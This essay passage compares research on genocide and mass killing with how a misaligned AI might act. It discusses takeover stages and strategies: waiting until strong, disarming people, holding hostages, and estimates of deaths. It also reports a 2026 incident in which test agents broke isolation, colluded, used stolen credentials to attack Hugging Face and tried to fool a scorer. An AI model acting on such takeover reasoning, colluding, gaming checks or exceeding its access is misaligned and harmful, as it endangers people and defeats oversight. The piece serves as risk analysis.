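Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, found a problem with the timing of Harff's data. Harff had measured conditions in the year before the genocide for crises that ended in one, but around the start of the crisis for the others. Nobody watching a new crisis could know which year to use. Hazlett re-estimated the model using conditions in the year before each crisis started. The figures below show how much each condition multiplied the odds of genocide or politicide, so a figure below 1 means lower odds.

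| Condition | Harff's data | Hazlett's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusionary ideology | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Autocracy | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Ethnic character of the ruling elite | 2.6 | 1.6, not significant |
| Earlier genocide | 3.4 | 1.8, not significant |
| Twice as much foreign trade | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Recent upheaval raised the odds slightly in both versions. Ideology became a stronger predictor after the correction, even though Hazlett measured it before the crisis began. This counts against the view that leaders invent an ideology to excuse killing they have already chosen in response to a crisis. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the scholars who judged which regimes had exclusionary ideologies almost certainly knew which had gone on to commit genocide.

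The result for ethnic elites supports Valentino. Governments dominated by one ethnic group are common, and most of them go through crises without committing genocide. Hazlett also built an alternative model based on the motives of regimes under threat, and it forecast genocide more accurately than the corrected version of Harff's. His aim was better forecasts, and he did not claim to have identified causes. Still, the statistics fit most easily with an explanation that includes both threat and ideology.

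### African governments facing rebellion

Straus compared governments that committed genocide with governments that might have done so. In Rwanda and in Sudan's Darfur region, the state responded to rebellion by destroying the group it associated with the rebels. Mali, Senegal and Ivory Coast also faced armed rebellions that drew on particular ethnic or regional groups, but none of them committed genocide.

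Straus attributes much of the difference to founding narratives. Rwanda's leaders after independence described the country as belonging to its Hutu majority, which had freed itself from Tutsi rule. Sudan's leaders described theirs as Arab, which left out many of the people of Darfur. In the other three countries, early leaders presented the nation as a union of many peoples. Straus traced what leaders had said long before the crises using a database of presidential speeches from 1960 to 2005, and he interviewed members of the elite in several of the countries.

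Straus argues that genocide requires more than a narrative. Leaders must agree, local officials must cooperate and ordinary people must comply, and any of these can fail. He also argues that leaders need not intend genocide from the start. Turner's generally admiring review, *Scott Straus, Making and Unmaking Nations* (2018), criticises him for sometimes treating what elites told him as fact. Politicians from countries that avoided genocide have an obvious reason to credit their nation's tolerance.

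Senegal also faced a smaller threat than Rwanda. Its separatists fought in the far south and were never likely to take the capital, while the Rwandan Patriotic Front had a real chance of taking the whole country. Ivory Coast is a better comparison because rebels seized its northern half in 2002. But French and UN troops then kept the two sides apart, and Rwanda's victims could not count on that kind of protection.

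Scholars also disagree about Ivory Coast's ideology. Van der Maat considers it exclusionary, while Straus thinks it restrained the country's leaders. Both have evidence, since the first president welcomed immigrants and preached dialogue, but politicians in the 1990s promoted a narrow idea of who was truly Ivorian. This disagreement makes it hard to say how much of the difference between the five countries is due to ideology.

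### Indonesia and Guatemala

Indonesia's army carried out mass killings without an ethnic enemy. On 1 October 1965, a group of officers and soldiers murdered six generals. General Suharto, who took command of the army, blamed the Communist Party, which had about three million members. Historians still dispute how far the party's leaders were involved, but ordinary members knew nothing of the plot and very few had weapons. Over the following months, soldiers and civilian militias killed between 500,000 and one million people they identified as communists, by Harff's estimate.

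Security and power explain much of the mass killing in Indonesia in 1965–66. The Communist Party was the army's strongest political rival, and the killings destroyed it as a political force. Suharto, the army general who then took power, ruled until 1998. Ethnic hatred played a small part in most places, since killers and victims often came from the same ethnic group and sometimes the same village.

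But the army spread the sort of beliefs about guilt and danger that Leader Maynard describes. Its newspapers published false stories that communist women had mutilated the generals' bodies, and officers told villagers that the communists had been preparing to murder them. The army also had an alternative to killing, because it held hundreds of thousands of people without trial, many for years. In West Java, where commanders relied more on arrests, far fewer people died, though the party was also weaker there. Indonesia therefore suggests that a hostile ideology need not be racial and that leaders can spread one very quickly.

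In Guatemala, racism and military strategy both made the Maya targets. The war between the government and left-wing guerrillas began in the 1960s, but Harff dates systematic killing from July 1978, when General Lucas García became president. Army units then massacred Maya villagers and forced others to resettle. In 1999 a UN-backed truth commission reported that 83 percent of the victims it could identify were Maya.

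The strategic explanation is that the guerrillas had moved into the Maya highlands, so an army attacking their supporters would mostly kill Maya. The ideological explanation is that officers assumed Maya villagers were natural allies of the guerrillas and placed little value on their lives. In the 1960s, the army killed several thousand civilians while fighting in the east, where most peasants were not Maya, so it did not need racism to massacre villagers. It later killed many more in the highlands, but the guerrillas there were also stronger, and nobody can say how many of the additional deaths were due to contempt for the Maya.

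Leader Maynard accepts that the army wanted to win the war, but argues that it considered such enormous violence a sensible way to win only because of its long-held beliefs about war and subversion. The massacres strengthened the guerrillas, so a purely pragmatic government should at least have had doubts.

### Colonial wars

The great colonial powers fought some enemies they regarded as equals and many they did not, so their wars are a useful test. Paul MacDonald's *Civilized Barbarism* examines 193 cases of European states and other great powers fighting colonial wars between 1816 and 2003. These states targeted civilians in 76 percent of the cases, compared with 31 percent in wars between states. They committed mass killing, by Valentino's definition, in 12 percent of the cases, compared with 6 percent in wars between states.

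MacDonald estimates how much several conditions raised the chance that a colonial power would target civilians:

| Condition | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The enemy used guerrilla tactics | 18 |
| The colonial power saw the enemy as a different race | 46 |
| Local rulers governed on the colonial power's behalf | 34 |
| The colony had a substantial settler population | 61 |

The result for race is the least secure. It weakens in some versions of the analysis that account for war aims and settlers. Also, 89 percent of the cases crossed racial lines, which leaves only about 20 that did not for comparison. The effect of settlers is hard to interpret too, because they often wanted the land and were often more racist than the officials sent to govern them.

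Comparing individual wars is more informative. In the Boer War, Britain burned farms and put families in camps where more than 20,000 civilians died, mostly children. But critics in Britain protested, officials tried to improve the camps, and the army put officers on trial for murdering prisoners. During the Zulu rebellion of 1906, colonial troops drove starving women and children back into the bush, and two of the decisive "battles" were little more than massacres. In Cyprus in the 1950s, British officials rejected collective punishment as unsuitable for "a more developed people". Racial contempt seems to have removed restraints on violence, although security reasoning alone was enough to create the Boer camps.

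The enemy's tactics mattered too. In 1846 the East India Company fought the Sikhs in open battle, praised their courage and exchanged prisoners with them. In 1855 it fought Santal guerrillas in Bengal and systematically destroyed their villages. Its officials considered neither people their equals, so race alone cannot explain the difference.

### Seeing victims as less than human

Dehumanisation means seeing people as less than fully human. It is often part of a hostile ideology, but a factory owner or a mercenary can see people this way without any political beliefs about them. In 2014 the UN's special adviser on preventing genocide said that the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide both began with dehumanisation. Many people assume that killers could not bring themselves to kill unless they thought of their victims as animals.

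Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, tested this assumption in five experiments. They distinguished instrumental violence, which is harming someone to get something else, from moral violence, which is harming someone because he seems to deserve it. In surveys, people who thought victims had less capacity to think and feel were more likely to support sweatshops and drone strikes that killed civilians, but no more likely to support capital punishment or drone strikes that killed terrorists. When the researchers described strangers in dehumanising rather than humanising language, participants were more willing to harm a stranger for money, but not more willing to harm him for behaving immorally.

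*Our Enemies Are Human. That’s Why We Want To Kill Them*, an essay by the same researchers in Behavioral Scientist, explains that people who want to punish someone need to believe he can understand and suffer, because punishing an object would make no sense.

At least one later team has replicated part of this work, according to the entry *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* in FORRT's replication database. The main dispute is about definitions. Other psychologists argued that the experiments measured only the denial that others have thoughts and feelings, and that broader dehumanisation might still encourage moral violence. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018), in *Reply to Fincher et al*, answered that their narrow definition was a strength because it could be tested precisely. The larger limitation is that the participants only imagined harming strangers,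 and nobody knows how well their answers predict what a soldier or militiaman would do.

Perpetrators have often seen their victims both as less than human and as human enemies. Rwandan extremists called Tutsi vermin but also accused them of plotting to enslave the Hutu, which only people could do. Himmler argued that Jewish children would grow up to take revenge, which assumed that they would remember and resent the killings as any person would. This evidence fits Leader Maynard's emphasis on guilt, since many perpetrators seem to have thought of their victims as people who deserved to die.

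### What ideology contributes

A hostile ideology makes a threat seem larger and makes people who have done nothing seem part of it. It can persuade even those with no experience of the supposed enemy. In Myanmar, the army killed and expelled Rohingya Muslims in 2017. Leader Maynard describes a village administrator there who had never met a Muslim and thanked Facebook for telling him the truth about them.

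Ideology also makes killing seem less wrong, by persuading people that the victims are guilty, don't belong, or barely count as human. It helps leaders recruit killers and keep the public quiet. Few perpetrators took part because they would have been killed for refusing. Leader Maynard thinks most weren't fanatics either. Some half believed the justifications, and others went along because everyone around them behaved as if the justifications were true. Without them, leaders' forces may be unwilling to act, as happened to Iran's shah in 1979.

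Security reasoning without a hostile ideology has been enough to motivate some attacks on civilians, such as the Boer camps and the massacres in eastern Guatemala. Leaders who tried to exterminate a whole people generally also believed that the people as a whole was dangerous or guilty.

### What an indifferent AI would need

An AI that placed no value on people would not need an ideology to weaken its moral objections to killing them, because it would have none. Its violence would be purely instrumental, in the sense Rai and his colleagues use, which is the kind of violence that dehumanisation makes easier for humans. It would also not need to recruit killers if machines carried out its decisions.

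The absence of a hostile ideology would protect people in some respects. The AI could judge the threat more accurately than an extremist would, and if it did, it would not consider a child or a farmer as dangerous as a chip engineer. It would also have no ideological reason to believe that only killing would remove the threat.

The two effects oppose each other. Suppose a ruler kills a person when the harm he expects from sparing them is greater than his reluctance to kill.

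| | Expected harm from each person spared | Reluctance to kill each person |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler without a hostile ideology | 0.01 | 2 |
| Ruler with a hostile ideology | 1 | 0.5 |
| Indifferent AI with accurate beliefs | 0.01 | 0 |

Only the second ruler kills. The AI sees the same small danger as the first ruler, but it kills too, unless killing would set it back by more than 0.01 per person in some other way or it can remove the danger at a smaller loss. An AI with no scruples could therefore kill without an ideology to exaggerate the threat.

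An AI that was indifferent to people might still overestimate the danger they posed, perhaps because so much human writing about AI describes a war between humans and AIs. An AI that had absorbed human ideas of justice might not be indifferent. It could conclude that people were guilty of something, such as mistreating animals or earlier AIs. It would then be closer to Leader Maynard's hardliners than to a cold strategist.

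## What the human record predicts for a dominant AI

As a misaligned AI gained power, people would become less dangerous and less useful to it, and fewer outsiders could punish it for harming people. The accounts of mass killing therefore have different implications for an AI that people could still defeat (a contested AI), one that they could no longer defeat but that still needed human workers, and one that did not need people at all (a self-sufficient AI).

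| | Contested AI | Dominant AI that needs workers | Self-sufficient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Cannot identify most of its opponents, and killing at random would create more | Can watch most people and punish individuals | Can watch everyone, but loses little by killing the innocent |
| Rivals | Has reason to hide until its opponents are weak | May want to remove people who could build another AI | Has little to fear except another AI |
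| Commitment problem | People have reason to strike before it gets stronger | Cannot convincingly promise to protect workers after machines replace them | Nobody can make it keep a promise |
| Disarmament | Cannot impose it | Can impose it, but its workers need some of the same tools and knowledge | Can enforce it for as long as it likes |
| Labour | Protects nearly everyone | Protects the workers and people they depend on | Protects nobody |
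| Outside restraint | Governments can retaliate, and it may need human allies | Other AIs, if there are any | Other AIs, or parties it has not yet met |

### While people could still defeat it

Classic arguments about AI risk assume that an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that without this assumption, an AI deciding whether to seek power faces much more complex trade-offs. A contested AI would face these trade-offs.

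In the bargaining model, the side that is losing ground has the motive for preventive war, and at this stage that side is humanity. An AI that expects to get stronger gains by waiting, as dictators tend to wait until a coup is unlikely before they purge their rivals. Greenblatt makes a similar argument in the discussion of his notes for Redwood Research. He thinks killing many people early would make the outcome less certain and provoke a stronger response, while the AI could simply keep building its power.

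Waiting also has risks. Suppose an AI would succeed 60 percent of the time if it attacked today and 65 percent of the time if it attacked in a month. It should wait unless it thinks there is more than about an 8 percent chance that it will be stopped during that month, perhaps because people discover it or another AI moves first. A reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that if several misaligned AIs existed, each would want to take over as quickly as possible, and risky plans would look better to all of them.

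The accounts disagree about how much killing to expect from a contested AI. Such an AI would need human labour and allies, have poor information and fear retaliation, which all suggest that it would avoid mass killing. But the research on civil wars found that armies killed more civilians as they weakened. Both could be right, because the reasons for restraint apply to an AI whose power is growing unnoticed, while the civil war finding applies to one that people have found and are fighting. If so, the most dangerous moment at this stage may be an attempt to shut the AI down that only partly succeeds.

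People would have more options now than they ever would again. They could cut off the AI's computing power, delete its copies, offer it a deal, or build another AI that they trusted and use it against the first. Soares thinks an AI would most want to prevent the last of these, so an AI that saw people building a rival would have a reason to stop waiting.

### While it still needs workers

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. In a joint interview with Asterisk, she and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed how many people that would take. Cotra asked about an AI population that needed only a thousand people doing unskilled work, wearing head cameras and earpieces through which the AI directed them. Lee thought it would take far more,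 perhaps tens of millions, because machines will need human help with small parts of many jobs, such as mining and repairing cables, and those jobs are spread all over the world.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about how long this stage might last. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society through human workers a decade or more before robots could replace them all. He puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent, and his median estimate is 50 years. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. If Lee is right, the need for labour might protect some people for a generation.

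Nazi Germany killed Polish teachers and officers because it feared they would lead a resistance. A dominant AI would have a similar reason to fear chip engineers and AI researchers, who could help build a rival, but it would need the engineers to replace its worn-out chips. Stalin killed many of his most experienced commanders and then had to fight without them. An AI that reasoned better than he did would probably keep its engineers alive and watch them closely.

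The AI would neither need nor particularly fear most people. Besides the workers' power to strike, these people's main protection might be their value as hostages, like the sons of Carthage's leading families whom Rome held. The workers would have a reason to obey as long as their families were alive, so the AI would have a reason not to kill those families.

Such an arrangement would last only until machines could do the work, and the AI couldn't convincingly promise to honour it afterwards. Workers who understood this would do better to strike early than late, but they might not know whether it was early or late. Cotra expects a period in which AI systems and robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining people are. Workers could then overestimate their power, and the AI could overestimate its independence from them, as Germany did when it starved millions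 of Soviet prisoners shortly before deciding that it needed them as workers.

An AI at this stage could probably disarm people more effectively than the Allies disarmed Germany after 1918. Disarmament would mean taking control of advanced chips and large computers and forbidding unsupervised AI research. Unlike the Allies, a single AI would have no partners to fall out with, and people could not do forbidden work in a foreign country, as Germany did. The weak point would be that workers who made the AI's chips might be able to divert some.

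People could therefore still refuse to work, slow down the building of the robots meant to replace them, or try to build a rival AI in secret. A secret project might be their only chance to regain control, but if the AI discovered it, the AI would have reason to think that disarming people had not worked. Iraq's fate suggests that secrecy can also be dangerous for those who really have disarmed. People who had given up on defeating the AI might be safer if they let it see everything.

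### Once it needs nobody

A self-sufficient AI would lose nothing by killing its workers except whatever value it placed on them. But its security motive for killing people would be weak, because they could hardly build a rival without the chips and electricity it controlled. Disarming them would probably make them nearly harmless. A person with no access to computers is much less dangerous than one with a laboratory, even if Soares is right that clever people would try to subvert any monitoring.

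A dominant AI might still kill disarmed people. Rome demolished Carthage after the city handed over its weapons, and governments have been more likely to begin a mass killing after a clear victory than after a settlement or stalemate. The strategic account suggests that harmless people are safer, because they give the AI less reason to kill them. The bargaining model suggests that they are in more danger, because they can no longer punish the AI for breaking a promise. Both can be true, because disarmament removes one reason to kill people without giving the AI a reason to keep them alive.

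One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought that if several AIs shared power, people should not hope to play them off against each other. He expected the AIs to cooperate in disempowering humanity and settle their own disputes separately, much as the European colonial powers constantly fought each other while they conquered everyone else. Another commenter saw no reason why AIs would find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people. The colonial comparison seems better as a warning than as a forecast, because the colonial powers needed local allies and so had some reason to treat them well, while self-sufficient AIs would not need such allies.

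At this stage people could do little more than comply, try to hide, or appeal to another AI. Any protection with a good chance of working would have to be in place already, such as an AI they had built and could trust.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Several researchers have guessed how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. The most detailed attempt is Greenblatt's. His 2025 notes for Redwood Research put the expected death toll at about half of all living people and the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent, given a takeover. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. He adds up three causes:

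| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| By-product of the AI's industry | 15% | about 30% |
| Killing to gain or keep power | 5%, if industry does not cause extinction | about 25%, if industry does not cause extinction |
| AI wants people dead, or something equivalent | 4% | no separate figure; 8% chance of many deaths |
| All causes together | about 25% | about 50% |

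Killing for power adds little to Greenblatt's estimate of the risk of extinction. His 5 percent chance of extinction from this cause applies only to the 85 percent of cases in which industry has not already killed everyone, so it adds about 4 percentage points to a total of about 25 percent. Killing for power adds much more to his estimate of deaths, about 21 points before allowing for overlap with the other causes. He apparently expects an AI seeking power to kill many people but seldom everyone.

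Only part of Greenblatt's figure covers preventive killing by a victor. It also includes deaths during the takeover and in earlier failed attempts. He doesn't say how much comes from an AI that has already won and kills people to stay in power. His reasoning implies that such killing would mostly come from an AI whose victory was incomplete, because he thinks extermination would help most where people were still at least a slight threat.

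For the same reason, he expects weaker AIs to kill more people. A very powerful AI could be almost certain of winning without killing anyone, while a weaker one would find that harder.

One reader disagreed with Greenblatt about how far this argument goes, saying that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to worry about attacks, sabotage and the building of a competitor, and that killing nearly everyone would make the rest of its plans much simpler. The reader concluded that almost any AI short of overwhelming power would benefit from doing this. Greenblatt answered that coups are surprisingly bloodless and that avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for the people behind them. Other readers replied that coup leaders want people to rule over, and that even those who want only a country's minerals have to fear sanctions on their exports.

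The readers make the stronger argument about coups, because a coup leader is restrained mostly by his need for subjects, supporters and customers. Greenblatt also argues that an AI can gain power gradually and would only endanger its plans by killing early. That argument doesn't depend on the comparison with coups, and it is stronger for an AI that nobody suspects than for one already at war.

### Christiano and Levin

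In a reply to Soares, Christiano called an AI takeover "reasonably likely" to involve billions of deaths, but put the probability nearer 50 percent than 99 percent. He also complained that Soares had not explained why it should be nearer 50 percent than 1 percent. In a separate list of guesses, he gave takeover a 22 percent chance and the death of most people because of a takeover an 11 percent chance, which is consistent with his estimate.

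He reasoned that an AI would gain little by killing people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. An AI might care about people to a similarly small degree. He could imagine putting the chance of this as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent. He weighed this against wars between AIs and other reasons to kill, including threats that a weak AI might carry out to make people back down. He said he hadn't thought about the question very much, because the risk was unacceptable whether it was 10, 50 or 90 percent.

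Levin, who set out his disagreement with Greenblatt in 2026, expects an AI takeover to kill almost everyone, with expected deaths of about 89 percent of humanity. Across all futures, including those without a takeover, he sees a 63 percent chance that AI kills less than 1 percent of humanity, a 29 percent chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, and an 8 percent chance of anything in between.

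He doubts that billions of people would passively let industry kill them. People who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately, and either they would defeat the AI in time or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. He also thinks populations are protected up to a point and then suddenly exposed. A regular army can largely shield civilians from a genocidal enemy, but terrible massacres can follow its defeat. Hospitals, power grids and factories also limit deaths until they fail. Finally, he thinks an AI able to kill half of humanity would usually be able to kill all of it many times over, so it would stop halfway only if its abilities and intentions matched very precisely.

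The 89 percent depends on what counts as a takeover. You get 89 percent if you count all of the 29 and 8 percent as takeovers and none of the 63 percent, and assume that half of humanity dies on average in the 8 percent, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is 89 percent. If 10 of the 63 points were takeovers in which few people died, expected deaths given a takeover would fall to about 70 percent of humanity. Much of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt may therefore come from how likely they think a takeover with few deaths is.

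### Why the estimates differ

Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on how much the AI would lose by sparing people. He thinks keeping them alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and almost certainly by less than a year. One reader objected that a billionth of the galaxies an AI could reach might still be a whole galaxy, and that an AI with only a slight preference for living people over dead ones might prefer the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI willing to give up a small share of its resources, however large they grew. Another reader found it implausible that an advanced AI would care in that way, which seemed to him a human habit.

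Greenblatt first put the chance that industry would kill a large fraction of people at 25 percent. He later became more pessimistic and put the chance that it would kill more than half at about 35 percent. He thought there was only about a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive, but he was more confident that some outside party would reward them for doing so.

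The estimates also depend on how long people would remain a threat. If an AI soon became so powerful that nothing people did could hurt it, as Christiano thinks very powerful AIs would be, it would gain almost nothing in security by killing them. Levin's argument that resistance leads to extermination depends on people being strong enough to be worth killing but too weak to win. It applies to a contested AI, or a dominant one whose workers could still hurt it, but less well to a self-sufficient AI, which could ignore or confine people whose resistance was failing.

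Levin also doubts that killing would stop partway, though human mass killings often have. Many Armenians, Herero and Soviet prisoners survived, and the victors of 1945 did not try to exterminate the Germans or the Japanese. Levin could reply that the partial killings stopped because of limits that might not constrain an AI, such as a lost war, a labour shortage, a chancellor worried about Germany's reputation, or victims who escaped abroad. That reply is reasonable for a single self-sufficient AI. Before an AI reached that stage, some of the same limits would apply.

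Levin adds that AIs may not be as rational as these arguments assume. He says that when current AI systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or openly malicious persona. An AI like that might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests, so we could predict little from estimates of what it would gain.

All these figures are judgements rather than measurements, and Greenblatt's have been unstable. Under Soares's post, he first gave a 50 percent chance that an AI would kill more than 99 percent of people after taking over. He lowered this to about a third after thinking about it "a bit more", and later to about 20 percent. The figures also cover different outcomes. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI changes someone without consent into an extremely different person, while Levin groups extinction with the survival of a few captives.

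Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, started from historical frequencies instead, including how often species died out after more capable ones appeared and how often threatening inventions proved disastrous. His averages suggest that AI would come to control roughly 16 to 26 percent of the resources people now use, but that the chance of it causing human extinction by 2070 is only between 0.03 and 4 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the others because he did not assume a takeover. Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as rough and dependent on subjective choices, and none of his groups of events consists of conquests or genocides. Including them would add cases where the stronger side feared the weaker one, but it would require deciding which conquests to count, and whether to count the many in which the victors wanted subjects.

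## Where the comparison between regimes and an AI fails

Freitas-Groff left conquests and genocides out of his averages. Adding them would mean treating an AI as one more ruler, but a dominant AI would differ from Stalin or the Ottoman leaders in how strong it was, what it knew, who worked for it and how long it could expect to last. Some of these differences make killing more likely, some make it less likely, and several have both effects.

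### A much wider gap in power

Goldstein applies his model of war only to AIs with roughly human power. He thinks that much weaker AIs would pose little risk, and that strategic models apply no more to much stronger ones than to "humans who step on ant-hills". The stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power widens.

In the earlier example of a side with a 90 percent chance of winning, a deal could leave the weaker side up to 0.2 of the prize. Suppose instead that the stronger side would win 999 times in 1,000 and lose only 0.0001 of the prize by fighting, rather than 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.9989 to the stronger side, so a deal can leave the weaker side at most 0.0011. A thousandth of what a dominant AI controlled might be plenty for people to live on, but they would have no way to make the AI keep the deal.

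The AI would also gain less from killing, because people would be less of a danger to it. The loss and the gain both shrink as the AI gets stronger, so we can't tell from its strength alone which is larger. That depends on which shrinks faster. The danger would shrink more slowly if people could still build a rival AI.

The comparison with ants also concerns a different kind of killing. Someone who flattens an anthill to build a house isn't afraid of ants, so the ants die as a by-product. People have killed some weaker animals for a reason closer to security. They exterminated wolves in Britain largely because wolves ate livestock and killing the wolves was less trouble than guarding every flock, although wolves never threatened human control of the country. Several European countries now protect wolves at some expense to farmers because enough people like having wolves, but an AI might have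 no such liking for people.

### Watching individuals

The armies Kalyvas studied often killed indiscriminately because they couldn't tell who was helping the enemy. An AI able to watch individuals would not have that problem, and evidence from Syria suggests that this could save lives. In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) sorted killings in the Syrian war into targeted and untargeted ones. Where greater internet access let the government watch people online, more of its violence was targeted. Areas with little access suffered more indiscriminate violence.

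But the Syrian government partly chose how much it knew. According to the University of Copenhagen's *CPH Tech Policy Brief 8*, which summarises Gohdes's book, the government deliberately cut off the internet as it launched violent offensives. A government that has decided to attack a whole district has little use for information about the individuals in it, so its choice of strategy may explain some of the link between information and restraint. The brief adds that online surveillance mattered less where the government had older sources of intelligence, such as its own men on the ground.

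Better information can also leave ordinary people worse off without killing them. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a dictator who can't identify his opponents has to keep everyone fairly content, while one who can identify them arrests them and spends less on everyone else. In Chinese counties, Xu finds that digital surveillance was followed by more arrests of activists and more spending on public security, but fewer public goods. An AI that could identify every plotter would likewise have less reason to offer anything to people who weren't plotting.

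Preventive killing depends on predicting what people will do, which is also harder than watching them. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that AI will not give autocrats the predictive control that its promoters promise, and cites China's swings between tightening control and abruptly loosening it. A dominant AI might not need to guess years ahead who would try to build a rival if it could react quickly. If people needed a year to build one and the AI could spot the work within a month, it would have at least eleven months to stop them.

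This is a good reason to expect less killing, but accurate information protects people only if the AI would lose something by killing them, as the earlier example of a ruler with a test for enemies showed. An AI might also worry more than a regime about enemies it missed, because a regime can survive a few undetected dissidents, while a single undetected rival might destroy the AI.

### Killers who don't need persuading

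Regimes have needed soldiers, policemen and clerks to carry out mass killings, and have had to persuade, pay or frighten them to take part. An AI that controlled enough machines would not need them, so it would not face refusals, desertions or leaks.

But human helpers have also made killings worse. During the terror of 1937, Soviet regional officials asked Moscow to raise their limits on executions and prison sentences. In Akçam's account, Ottoman provincial governors pressed Istanbul to extend the killing of Armenians across the empire. Before anyone had ordered it, Höppner proposed killing Jews who could not work. Machines that only followed instructions would not suggest more victims to win promotion.

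An AI might also consist of many separate copies, which would have to cooperate. Goldstein considers the objection that AIs without their own government could not organise well enough to fight people. He answers that they could organise gradually, perhaps beginning with joint research and strikes against their employers, then setting up a police force to protect AIs, and eventually collecting taxes. He adds that they could fight a guerrilla war without any government.

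AI agents have since organised themselves much faster than that, though for a smaller purpose. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, sent three people to examine the agents' records, including Cotra and Greenblatt, whose forecasts appear above. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the results.

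Of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some considered whether it was ethical. METR describes one that refused to take part. Another decided not to delete or restart the company's machines but went on using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. One agent that carried on reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it." In more than a thousand records, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

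Copies of an AI can therefore refuse, but in this case they rarely did. Leader Maynard describes many human perpetrators similarly, as people who went along because everyone around them did. The comparison is loose, since breaking into a company's computers is much less serious than killing, and developers train AI systems especially hard not to help kill anyone.

### Longer plans

Many of the rulers in the historical cases killed to stop rivals from taking office from them or their party. Ordinary people could switch an AI off or replace it with another AI, but they could not take its place themselves. An AI would therefore have fewer human rivals than a dictator, but it might care about the remaining danger for much longer.

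Suppose people have a 0.1 percent chance each year of overthrowing whoever rules them. A dictator who expects to rule for six years, the median, faces a total risk of about 0.6 percent and may well ignore it. An AI that plans for the next thousand years faces a total risk of about 63 percent, so the same people, doing the same things, would be a serious worry to it.

That result depends on the yearly risk staying the same. If the risk started at 1 percent and halved every year as the AI grew stronger, the total would be only about 2 percent, however far ahead the AI planned. Nearly all of that risk would fall in the first few years, so killing people later would gain the AI almost nothing. Planning further ahead therefore makes killing more attractive mainly if people remain dangerous, for example because any rival AI they built, however late, would be as powerful as the first.

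A patient AI would also have a reason to wait, because it could kill people later if they turned out to be dangerous but couldn't bring them back if they turned out to be useful. Guarding them would use resources every year, and over a thousand years the total might favour killing them. That reason would weaken if the AI's resources grew, because guarding would take up a smaller and smaller share of them.

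Rulers also die, and their successors sometimes reverse their policies. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, the new Soviet leaders announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. People confined by an AI could not count on outliving it. Their best hope might be that the AI replaced itself with a newer version whose goals were somewhat different, and those goals could be worse.

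### Whether a misaligned AI would act rationally

Most of these arguments assume that an AI would weigh what it would gain by killing against what it would lose. Levin, who expects some misaligned AIs to be deluded or malicious, imagines one that runs a physics experiment, gets a result that overturns its understanding of the world, and sets out to kill everyone even at great risk to itself.

The attack on Hugging Face does not fit this description well. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, which requires an agent to break into a program through a specified flaw and bring back hidden text as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Within hours the agents had worked out how to forge the hidden text. But they had read a published paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would examine the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified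 flaw. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and that search led to the attack.

METR had an AI sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
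| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100. METR did not have time to check this sorting in detail, but the agents' written reasoning supports it. The agents pursued a goal by steps that made some sense, and nothing METR quotes suggests that they wanted to hurt anyone.

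But they were wrong about the most important fact. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up the check they feared, so they could have submitted the forged text and passed. Many also did not clearly understand how attacking Hugging Face would help. They seem less like Levin's deranged AI than like the rulers in the historical cases, some of whom acted methodically on false beliefs about their enemies. An AI with the same fault might greatly overestimate the danger from people and then act efficiently to remove it.

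One incident can't refute Levin's claim, which is about what usually happens. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Testing the claim would require knowing the agents' motives in all of these cases, and in cases nobody has noticed.

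A different kind of irrationality is easier to measure. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues asked AI models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided the models' errors into bias and variance. Bias is consistent error, such as giving the same wrong answer every time, while variance is inconsistent error, such as giving a different wrong answer each time. Total error is the square of the bias plus the variance, and the paper defines incoherence as the share that comes from variance. If the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance 0.3, the incoherence is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75 percent.

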